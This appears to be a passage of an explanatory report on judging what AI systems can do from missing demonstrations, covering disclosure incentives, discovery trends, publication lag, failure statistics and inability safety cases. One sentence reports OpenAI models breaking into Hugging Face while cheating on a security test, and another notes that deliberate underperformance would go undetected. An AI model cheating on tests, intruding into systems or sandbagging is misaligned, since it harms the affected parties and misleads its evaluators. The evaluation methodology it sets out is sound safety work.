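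Unit prices are more useful for judging a particular task. Barber and Denain heard that a single training task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to write, and they cite an estimate of about $2,400 for the computing needed to train on it. A set of 500 tasks in a new subject would then cost $100,000 to $1 million to write and about $1.2 million to train on. A simple copy of a website adds about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack adds about $300,000. A leading laboratory can easily afford these sums, but most university departments can't, so for many subjects *a* depends on whether a handful of companies care about the subject.

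The companies also tend to build on abilities that models already have. A model learns by comparing attempts that succeed with attempts that fail, so it learns nothing from a task it always fails. Several interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, before training started. Some buyers include a few harder tasks for later. Still, models get less training in subjects where they never succeed, which helps keep their success rate at zero.

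In Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office in 2025. Claude did poorly, and Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to missing scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and business tools that were easier to use. Vending-Bench, a test by the startup Andon Labs, has models run a simulated vending-machine business. Far fewer people have worked on software for either test than on Claude Code, a coding tool that has paying customers and competes with several similar products.

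So the shop's poor results were weak evidence about what the same model could have done with a coding agent's budget. They were still some evidence, because shopkeeping may be harder for a language model than programming. A program's tests reveal an error within seconds, while a bad purchase may take weeks to show up as a loss. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that a second phase had gone much better, but the company had changed both the model and the tools, so it is hard to say how much the tools contributed. Researchers still disagree about how much unused ability current models have.

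In coding, by contrast, heavy investment has produced results in ordinary work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in July that on 8% of the days contributors worked in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without assistance, up from 2% a year earlier. If a coding task has a large market and still no AI system does it, it is hard to blame a lack of effort.

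### Where discovery sped up in 2026

If incentives shape which AI capabilities people demonstrate, discoveries should have accelerated most where people spent the most. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compiled data for this comparison in Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush's August 2026 note, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* They plotted public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms, and checked whether the slope changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

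Security changed most. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and public databases give each reported one a number.

| Software | Reported in all of 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Of these, credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18, possibly 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

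The US national database had recorded as many flaws by early August as in all of 2025. Serious flaws also increased, though generally less than minor ones. Epoch AI separately found a sharp rise in flaws rated high or critical around late March, when Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model.

In mathematics the acceleration was smaller and harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI helped solve three problems from five well-known lists, and METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. Solutions to the many problems posed by Paul Erdős also seemed to come faster, but their dates are unreliable. The count predates most of the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

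Optimisation, which here means making a known procedure faster or better, showed no clear change in the pace of improvement in any of seven series. Stockfish, a chess program, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and none of the gain was credited to AI. The 2025 release of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, was 0.6% faster, compared with a 13.1% gain the year before. The record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia had not been broken since October 2023. People still held the record for the theoretical speed of multiplying very large matrices. AI set records in two contests for training small models quickly, one on images and the other, nanoGPT, on text, but the pace of improvement did not clearly change in either.

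METR found this puzzling, because in January researchers had used AI to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. It offered four possible explanations for the differences between fields: spending, difficulty, disclosure and data quality.

### Testing the four explanations

Spending is a good candidate explanation for the security results. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws, and other laboratories had similar programmes. Fear may also have led companies to pay for more searches by ordinary methods, which would help explain why so few of Microsoft's reports mention AI. A lack of spending could explain some of the flat series, since no comparable programme is known for chess software or Wikipedia compression.

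A lack of reason to pay does not explain the missing demonstration on nanoGPT. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips of a fixed type. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Improvements are easy to check, and the contest is popular with AI companies as a test of whether models can do research, so *a* is close to 1.

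Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents' work on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Over two weeks, the agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 hours on H200s, which are among the more powerful AI chips. The best agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

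METR (2026) measured the return on money directly in a July experiment on the timed version. It gave agents up to $10,000 each for models and computing, and let them work for up to five days. After repeated checks, the two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had cut training time by about 1.5% and 1% respectively. Human contributors spent very roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1%. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

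METR admits that its software for running the agents was wasteful, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of most bills. Cheaper experiments would have saved money, but METR doubts that they would have raised the final speed-up. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget produced roughly the same small improvement, so a much larger gain would need an enormous budget. Older models made no gains that held up when checked, however much was spent on them.

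This pattern suggests difficulty. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a short robot in an orchard, which picks the low apples faster than a person but can't reach the high ones. Let λ be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, *r* the rate at which it finds them and *x* the money spent. If only the agent works, then:

share of improvements still unfound = λ·e^(−*rx*) + (1 − λ)

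With λ at 0.3, more spending brings the unfound share down towards 70% but never below it. Running a second copy of the same model doesn't help once the easy finds are gone, because both copies have the same flaw. A better model raises λ, which makes further finds possible.

The contest's history supports this. METR (2026) classified the records in April and found that only one of the first 20 used a newly invented idea, compared with a third of the records from January 2025 onwards. Contestants had used up many known techniques before capable agents arrived. Security is different because there is a great deal of software that experts have never searched closely, and fixing a flaw in one program does not make a flaw in another harder to find.

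Agents are also improving quickly. In Prime Intellect's later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts at the step-counting version without internet access. Some attempts ran for more than a week on eight chips. The models started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. No model found a fundamentally new method. Fable 5's result shows much more ability than the flat public record suggests, but it would not appear in that record because people had already done better.

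Secrecy may explain part of the gap between public records and private progress. Google and OpenAI have both announced that AI made their own systems more efficient, but a company has good reason to keep most such gains private. Anthropic has also limited how much Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models, which reduces attempts by outsiders. Still, secrecy is a poor explanation for the slow progress in nanoGPT, where contestants gain by publishing and Prime Intellect released its agents' records in full.

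Poor data could hide a modest acceleration, since Gurobi reports its speed only once a year and contestants may use AI without saying so. Progress on nanoGPT did pick up in late 2025. A sixfold rise like OpenSSL's would be much harder to miss in Stockfish, where a tester plays every new version against the same opponent 20,000 times.

Spending probably explains much of the rise in security, but the nanoGPT record can't be explained without the difficulty of the task. For the chess and compression records, outsiders can't yet tell whether the explanation is spending or difficulty, because nobody has published an attempt on the scale of Prime Intellect's. A flat nanoGPT record is therefore real evidence about the models people tried, and much stronger evidence than a flat compression record.

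### When the buyers are criminals

Criminals have a reason to want AI that can break into computers, because they keep what they steal. Yet defenders saw few attacks run largely by AI before autumn 2026. That may not have meant the models weren't good enough.

Tests had already given reason to doubt that. In July, Epoch AI discussed an incident in which OpenAI's models, acting without human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry argued that this should not have been very surprising. The UK AI Security Institute and others had shown that models could find flaws in realistic systems and write working programs to exploit them.

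Criminals' alternatives and access, which the later questions on the checklist cover, better explain the lack of a visible surge in attacks. Criminals had cheaper substitutes, since stolen passwords and known flaws still worked. They also had worse access than defenders, who got free credits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first, and the makers of other leading models tried to block requests for help with attacks. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of flaws attackers were known to have used grew 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of reported flaws grew 45%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so delay may account for some of the difference.

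In autumn 2026, AI-assisted attacks rose. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre linked the rise to cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, and to resold access to commercial models. Both make attacks cheaper to attempt.

Suppose an observer in spring 2026 thought it 50% likely that the best models could run such attacks. Suppose also that, if they could, there was a 30% chance that criminals would make a serious attempt, an 80% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 50% chance that investigators would recognise and report AI's part in it. Even if the models were capable, the chance of a report would then be 12%, so the earlier lack of reports should have lowered the observer's estimate only from 50% to 47%.

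The lack of attacks was stronger evidence about the models criminals could afford. If those had been good enough in spring, an attempt would have been much more likely, so seeing none was fair evidence that they weren't. It was a mistake to extend that conclusion to the best models, or to the following autumn. A security team that wanted warning of the rise would have learned more by testing each new open model and tracking the price of resold access than by counting attacks.

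## Judging whether a success would have become known

Criminals keep quiet about their successes, which is one reason the lack of reported attacks was weak evidence. Law-abiding people sometimes keep quiet too. The chance that a success becomes public, *p* in the formula, may be close to 1 for a proof of a famous conjecture and close to 0 for a way to break a code.

The title of a 2011 essay by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg expresses a common thought, "If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now". Someone who follows the news can be confident at lunchtime that the prime minister didn't resign that morning, even though no journalist has reported that nothing happened. They can't be confident of this about the treasurer of a distant village council.

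Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) list Goldberg's five conditions for this kind of reasoning in the notes to *The epistemology of absence-based inference*. Some source must cover the subject, do so reliably, have had enough time, and have stayed silent. The listener must also be in a position to notice a report. The philosopher Axel Gelfert added that news has to spread beyond whoever first has it, since a national newspaper may depend on a global agency, which depends on a reporter in the field.

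AI companies and mathematicians would hear of a proof of a famous conjecture within days. But nobody covers bookkeeping at mid-sized firms, so an AI system could do the accounts at hundreds of them without any publication reporting it. Not having heard of a success is much weaker evidence that there hasn't been one than searching the specialist literature and finding nothing, and a search takes little effort.

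People often forget that successes take time to become public. In the earlier example of a task with paying customers, 90% of successes became public, and the absence of a demonstration lowered the probability that the task was feasible from 50% to 26%. If only 30% of successes become public within three months, the absence of a demonstration three months after the first suitable model appeared lowers that probability only to 44%, even if someone tried the task at once.

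### What companies choose to reveal

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analyzed what buyers should infer from a seller's silence. The sellers know the quality of their product and can prove it. They may say nothing, but they can't lie. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 0.5, every seller above 0.5 gains by proving its product's quality. The remaining silent sellers then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 gain by proving theirs too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain, so buyers can take silence as a sign of low quality.

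That is a fair way to judge a company that launches a model without giving its score on a test that all its rivals report. But it assumes that the company has a score. In 1985, Ronald Dye considered what happens if some sellers have never tested their product and can't prove that they haven't. A seller with a poor result can then stay silent, because buyers can't tell it from a seller with no result.

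Let *q* be the share of sellers who have tested. A seller who has tested reveals the result if it is better than what buyers assume about silent sellers. The cut-off, *t*, is therefore the average quality of the silent group. That group contains the untested sellers, a share 1 − *q* with an average quality of 1/2, and the tested sellers below the cut-off, a share *q·t* with an average of *t*/2. So:

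*t* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *q·t*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *q·t*]

which gives

*t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*))

If half of the sellers have tested, a silent seller's expected quality is 0.41, not far below the 0.5 that buyers would assume if they knew nothing. If 90% have tested, it is 0.24, and if 99% have, it is 0.09. Most leading AI companies have presumably run their models on the popular coding tests, so silence about one of those tests suggests a poor result. Few have tried to decipher the Indus script, so their silence about it is nearly uninformative. An outsider can sometimes improve the evidence by asking whether a company has run the test. If the company admits that it has but won't give the result, the outsider can rule out the possibility that it is silent because it never ran the test.

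A seller that knows its product's quality might still stay silent because revealing it would help rivals or do some other harm, a case Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure causes a loss of *c*, a seller at the cut-off quality *t* is indifferent when *t* − *c* equals the silent sellers' average, *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*. With a loss of 0.3, every seller below 0.6 stays silent, including some with better-than-average products. With a loss of 0.5 or more, no seller discloses, so silence carries no information about quality.

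AI companies have strong reasons both to publicize a success and to keep it quiet. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe. Announcing an impressive result helps with investors, but it may bring regulation if the result is dangerous, and describing the method helps rivals.

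OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in September 2026 shows a way around this conflict that the economists' models don't include. The company announced that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. Investors could learn that the ability existed, but most outsiders could not check it. A company that can get much of the credit through an announcement has less need to give a demonstration, so the lack of one is weaker evidence that the ability is missing. The announcement is also weaker evidence than a demonstration would be, because a company preparing to sell shares gains from sounding capable.

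### How people interpret silence

People seem to make allowances of this kind without any training in economics. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, modelled a silent person as weighing what they want others to believe against the need to be accurate. Someone who stays silent about a claim that would help them probably thinks it is false. The inference is stronger if that person is likely to know the truth and would face serious consequences for lying.

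In the first experiment, 325 British participants read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about a tax reform. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member with no role in finance, and the question was asked either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or by a journalist in the street. When the question was whether the reform had made the country richer, participants took silence as a sign that it hadn't. When the question was whether the reform had worsened the debt, they took silence as a sign that it had. They drew stronger conclusions from the minister's silence than from the junior member's, and from silence in Parliament than in the street. The model accounted for 98% of the variation among the eight average answers.

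The results of a second experiment fitted the model less well. Participants judged whether an employee had committed an offence, such as embezzlement, after a colleague declined to say. Under the model, an enemy's silence should have suggested innocence most strongly if the two worked together every day and the question came up at an official inquiry. Participants instead drew stronger conclusions when the colleague rarely saw the employee, or when the question came up at a party. Young and colleagues suspect participants thought even an enemy might hesitate to inform on a colleague, but they had not found a version of the model that reproduced the results.

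That complication is common in AI. If investors ask a company whether its model can do a profitable job, the company would like to say yes, knows the answer and faces penalties for lying, so silence suggests the answer is no. But if they ask whether the model can break encryption, the company has reason to keep quiet either way.

### Two historical silences

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Most cryptographers had assumed they couldn't. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ did not make this work public until December 1997.

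A discovery is most likely to stay secret when everyone able to make it has the same reason to hide it. Anyone who argued in 1975 that public-key cryptography must be impossible, because someone would have announced it, would have been wrong. The people most likely to find it worked for agencies that published almost nothing. But GCHQ's secrecy kept the idea from the public for only a few years, because academics could also find it and gained by publishing. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their version of Williamson's method in 1976, and three researchers at MIT devised a system much like Cocks's in 1977.

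The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. In April he wrote to Stalin that the lack of papers meant the work must have become secret, and that the Soviet Union should build a bomb. He was right about the secrecy, since American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back such papers. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British programme, so Flyorov's letter may not have been decisive.

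Flyorov could draw this conclusion because physicists had published roughly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery. So many people in several countries were unlikely to have lost interest in an exciting subject at once. GCHQ's work left no such gap in the published literature, because there had been no public research on the subject before.

If an AI company stops publishing results on one task but keeps publishing on others, it may have found something it wants to keep secret, or it may have moved the staff to another project. The first explanation becomes more likely if several companies stop at about the same time.

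### Results that AI companies held back in 2026

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so even a company that means to publish everything will have seen results that aren't yet public. In cryptography, companies also held results back on purpose.

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two improved attacks that its researchers found with the Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a version of AES, a very widely used cipher, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use.

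Results that did affect systems in use were disclosed only in part. In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new American standards for resisting quantum computers. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

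*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer and involved at least three companies, with Google playing a smaller part. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could if they spent enough on computing. They would have had to spend more than anyone had so far, and an outsider in October could not have known what the companies believed or how much money it would take.

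These events suggest that *p* falls as a result becomes more serious. The July attacks were harmless enough to publish, so anyone who judged AI's code-breaking ability by the published attacks was using a sample that left out the most worrying ones. The strongest published result in a sensitive field is better treated as a minimum estimate of what AI can do there.

Outsiders didn't benefit much from several companies having made similar findings. If three companies each had an independent 30% chance of publishing within six months, there would be a 66% chance (1 − 0.7^3) that at least one would. But these companies were all consulting the same government, so their silence could have a common cause, just as failed attempts can share a flaw. If the government could persuade all of them to wait, the chance would be closer to 30%.

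The December statement is good evidence, though it is not a demonstration, because nobody outside can check it. Both companies said they had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now but would now do it in the first half of 2027, which is expensive and disruptive. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive communications, had already advised everyone to switch. A company might exaggerate to impress investors, but it is harder to see why the NSA would exaggerate too.

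Further silence about code-breaking should count for even less. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, but that it is unclear whether all of them did. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause. If there was a pause, it lowered *a* as well as *p*, because fewer people were trying.

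The table gives rough starting values for *p*, the chance that a checkable result would become public within a year. The values are based on judgment, not measurement, and can be adjusted for the case at hand.

| Success | Reason to publish | Reason to keep quiet | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test that rivals report | Customers and investors notice | Very little | 0.9 |
| Solution to a famous open problem | Fame | The company may save it for a launch | 0.9 |
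| Cheaper way to train models | Prestige, recruitment | Rivals would copy it | 0.2 |
| Routine office work inside a firm | Very little | Nobody bothers to write it up | 0.2 |
| Attack on encryption in use | Defenders can prepare | Attackers could use it, and governments may object | 0.1 |

### Missing side effects

Some evidence doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to publish. If people were using AI for a task on a large scale, there would be side effects, and the absence of those effects counts against the claim that they are. The gap Flyorov noticed in the journals was one such side effect, since the physicists could hide their results but not the fact that they had stopped publishing.

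In 2025 the programmer Mike Judge applied this reasoning to AI coding in the essay "Where's the Shovelware?". Shovelware is low-quality software produced in bulk. Many developers said that AI had made them extraordinarily productive. Judge replied that if so, "we should be seeing 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", an online shop for computer games, but Judge's figures on new software showed no surge. Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools had become good.

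Later counts support the objection. Sensor Tower, an analytics firm, estimated the App Store figures below, which Tilley reported in *The Vibe Coding Effect?* and Sellers (2026) reported in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) compiled the others in *The Customer Is the Builder*. PyPI and crates.io are public libraries of reusable code for the programming languages Python and Rust. A push is an upload of changes to GitHub, the main site where developers share code.

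| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New App Store apps | Fell 48% from 2016 to 2024 | Rose 30% in 2025, then doubled to about 560,000 in the first half of 2026 |
| New PyPI packages | Grew 1% a year, December 2022 to January 2025 | Grew 23% a year from February 2025 |
| New crates.io packages | Grew 19% a year over the same period | Grew 123% a year from February 2025 |
| GitHub pushes | Grew 15% a year on average | Grew 80% in the year to early 2026 |
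| App Store downloads | Grew 3% in 2025 | Grew 2% in the first half of 2026 |

Another analytics firm, Appfigures, counted a somewhat smaller rise in 2025. Submissions grew 24% to 557,000, which the firm calls the first meaningful increase since 2016 (*The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year*, 2025). Malo and colleagues warn that their series can't prove that AI caused the growth, because spam and changes in the libraries' rules may have contributed.

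Judge was probably right about the tools of 2023 and 2024. Growth in new Python packages had slowed after ChatGPT appeared, from 26% a year to 1%. Judge's argument failed for the coding agents that arrived in early 2025, because their effects had not had time to show up in counts of finished software.

Finished software was also a poor place to look for a large effect. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and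 launching a product.

If a third of developers had adopted all these tools by mid-2025, and had previously released software as often as everyone else, a 30% increase in their releases would have raised the total by about 10%. Almost nobody would have noticed, because total releases had often grown by more than that in a year. The lack of a surge in releases was therefore weak evidence against a large gain in coding speed, although it was good evidence against a tenfold gain in finished products. The doubling in the App Store is too large for a 30% gain among existing developers to explain, so much of it probably came from people who had never released an app before.

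Downloads have hardly grown. Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces they studied, and that a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. They can't tell whether the apps are poor or people haven't found them. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the claim that AI helps people make software that many others want. People have limited time for apps, so total downloads might stay flat even if the new ones were excellent.

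Some of the missing use may also be in places these counts don't cover, since a tool that a company builds for its own staff never appears in an app store. Malo and colleagues cite a survey of organisations in which 32% of respondents said they had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with coding agents.

Anyone repeating Judge's argument for another task should choose a side effect close to the work itself and use data that run well past the arrival of the models in question. In coding, the estimated effect on saved changes was six times the effect on releases, so counting saved changes would have been a better test of whether developers were writing code faster.

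## Reading published failures: which system was tested, and how often

When researchers publish a failed attempt to do a task with AI, we know that someone tried. We are still uncertain about *s*, the chance that the attempt would have succeeded if the task were feasible. That chance depends on which system the researchers used and how they used it.

Two papers might both conclude that "AI cannot do this" even though one is much stronger evidence than the other. If you think it 50% likely that the best current model can do a task, how far a reported failure should lower your estimate depends on which model was tested and how well. If researchers tested the best model well enough to have an 80% chance of seeing it succeed if it can do the task, the failure should lower your estimate to 17%. If they tested a small model from two years earlier, which would have had only a 20% chance of success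 even if the best model can do the task, your estimate should fall only to 44%.

### What to check

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model and version | "ChatGPT" has run on very different models, and developers sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones |
| Date of the test | A better model may have come out before the paper did |
| Reasoning mode | A model that fails when it answers at once may succeed when it reasons first |
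| Tools and scaffold | A model may need to search, run code or check its work |
| Budget | Failure at ten cents a task leaves open what ten dollars would achieve |
| Number of attempts | One attempt can easily miss an ability that shows up one time in ten |
| Wording of the conclusion | A test of one model is weaker evidence about "AI" |

Most of these details also appear in a 13-item reporting checklist that *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes for journals. Under the proposal, editors would reject any paper that doesn't state the exact model version, the reasoning mode (if the model has one), or whether its claims are about the best available AI or a particular class of product. Stating all three would take about two sentences.

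If a paper doesn't report a setting, a reader can reasonably guess that the researchers used the default, and treat the failure as evidence about the default only. None of these checks would reveal a model that underperformed on purpose.

### How far behind the tests are

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how old the models in published tests are. They searched OpenAlex, a public index of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT" in their titles, and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law and programming.

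For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. They ranked models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points. The top score was rising by about 12.5 points a year, so the typical paper tested a model roughly ten months behind the best. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year.

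The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about dates. Of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process, only 18.4% stated when the tests took place. For the rest, they assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming the day of publication instead raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year before publication lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points, but researchers who record the date may also choose better models, so that figure may not hold for the others. The typical paper was behind under every assumption, but it is much less certain that it was a full generation behind.

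By the time you read a paper, the model it tested has fallen further behind the best one. Suppose researchers tested a model 3.5 points behind the best, published the results six months later, and you read the paper a year after that. If the top score kept rising at the same rate, the tested model would now be about 22 points behind, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

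The index also misses poor testing of good models, because it scores each model by its best result under any settings. A paper that tested the leading model with reasoning switched off would show no gap. Among papers on models that can reason, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether reasoning was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to them.

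Despite these omissions, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts (probably between 47% and 58%) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and such claims have become more common each year. Doctors and officials who read only the abstract can't tell that the evidence came from one model.

None of this shows that the findings are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, which might have failed too. They had also expected papers with negative conclusions to lag further behind than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference. Still, the lag weakens negative conclusions more, because a newer model can probably pass a test that an old model passed, but may also pass one that the old model failed. For a hospital that plans to use the small, cheap model in the study, a test of that model is the right evidence, however far the model is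 behind the best.

### What a run of failures rules out

Even a test of the right model may include too few attempts. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it fails all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate reasonably compatible with *n* straight failures, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

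*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model fails all n trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n. After 100 failures, the bound is about 3%. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 failures (299 by the exact formula). The approximation is rough for ten trials, where the exact bound is 26%, so ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time.

The more often users can try, the lower the success rate that testing needs to rule out. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts and recognise a success needs a success rate of only 0.3% to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be under about 0.005%. Showing this would take about 58,000 trials without a success, which few evaluators could afford for a long task.

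The rule also applies only to the setup that produced the failures. Repeated runs of one setup share its flaws, so 300 failures with reasoning off are only weak evidence that the same model would fail with reasoning on.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task. If it can, there is a 30% chance that a particular setup brings the ability out, in which case each run succeeds 10% of the time. Otherwise, every run fails. After 30 failures, the probability that the model can do the task falls from 50% to 42%. After 300 failures, it is 41%. The last 270 runs added almost no information because the first 30 had already shown that the setup probably didn't work.

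Now suppose the researchers divide the 300 runs among ten setups, each with an independent 30% chance of bringing the ability out. If all the runs fail, the probability drops to about 3%. The true figure would be higher, because real setups usually share weaknesses. Varying the setup is still a far better use of the money. Varying the tasks helps too, so one run on each of 300 problems is more informative than a hundred runs on each of three.

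### When to call a dangerous capability absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turned this reasoning into a formal test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, written for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Evaluators first choose a threshold, *p*₀, the success rate they want to rule out. They then assume that the model's true rate is at least that high, and reject this assumption only if it would make so few successes very unlikely. The test is one-sided because evaluators only want to know whether the rate is below the threshold. A small study with no successes can't establish that a capability is absent, since even a capable model might fail a few times in a row.

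A cautious test may also fail a harmless model. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the model succeeds 0.1% of the time. If evaluators run 299 trials and allow no successes, the model has a 26% chance of failing the test by succeeding at least once. Allowing two successes reduces that chance to about 3%, but the test then needs 628 trials.

Sequential testing reduces that effort somewhat by letting evaluators stop once the evidence is clear. After each trial, they update the likelihood ratio of the harmless rate, 0.1%, to the threshold, 1%. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a success divides it by ten. If evaluators stop at 19 to 1 in favor of the harmless rate, they need 326 trials when every trial fails, and each success adds about 250 more. For a harmless model, this takes a little over 400 trials on average, about a third fewer than the fixed test. Bukkapatnam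 and Karuturi put the saving at up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

Testing for several capabilities takes more trials of each, because every test is another chance to miss one. The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten capabilities and an overall error of 5%, each test may have an error of only 0.5%, which raises the number of failures needed to rule out a 1% success rate from 299 to about 530.

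Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered. The evaluators had run too few trials to rule out the success rates that mattered for the accompanying policy claims, though the models may still have lacked the capabilities.

### Inability arguments

Developers rely on negative results when they argue that a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For AI, the simplest safety case is an inability argument, which holds that a model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards.

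*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer starts with the easiest ways in which the model could help someone do serious damage. One is helping a technically skilled person with no security training match an apprentice security specialist at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model can't help with that, it probably can't help with anything harder. The developer then tests the model, both alone and with people using it, on practice tasks that require the same skills. If the model does badly enough throughout, the developer concludes that it adds no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, because developers can't write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of.

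The argument fails if the practice tasks don't resemble real attacks or if the tests understate the model's ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and denies that evaluations can establish any upper limit on capability. That is right if the limit has to hold for every possible setup and budget, but a developer can still show that success is unlikely at a stated price, and the evidence is stronger if the model fails an easy test.

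*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with tests easier than the real task. One called HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that clearly fails with that much help is unlikely to find flaws in a large program by itself. Success would be weak evidence that it could do the real task, so evaluators would then move on to more realistic and expensive tests. A failure on an easy test is therefore better evidence of inability than a failure on a hard one, provided the model really tried and didn't refuse.

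### From "does not" to "cannot rule out"

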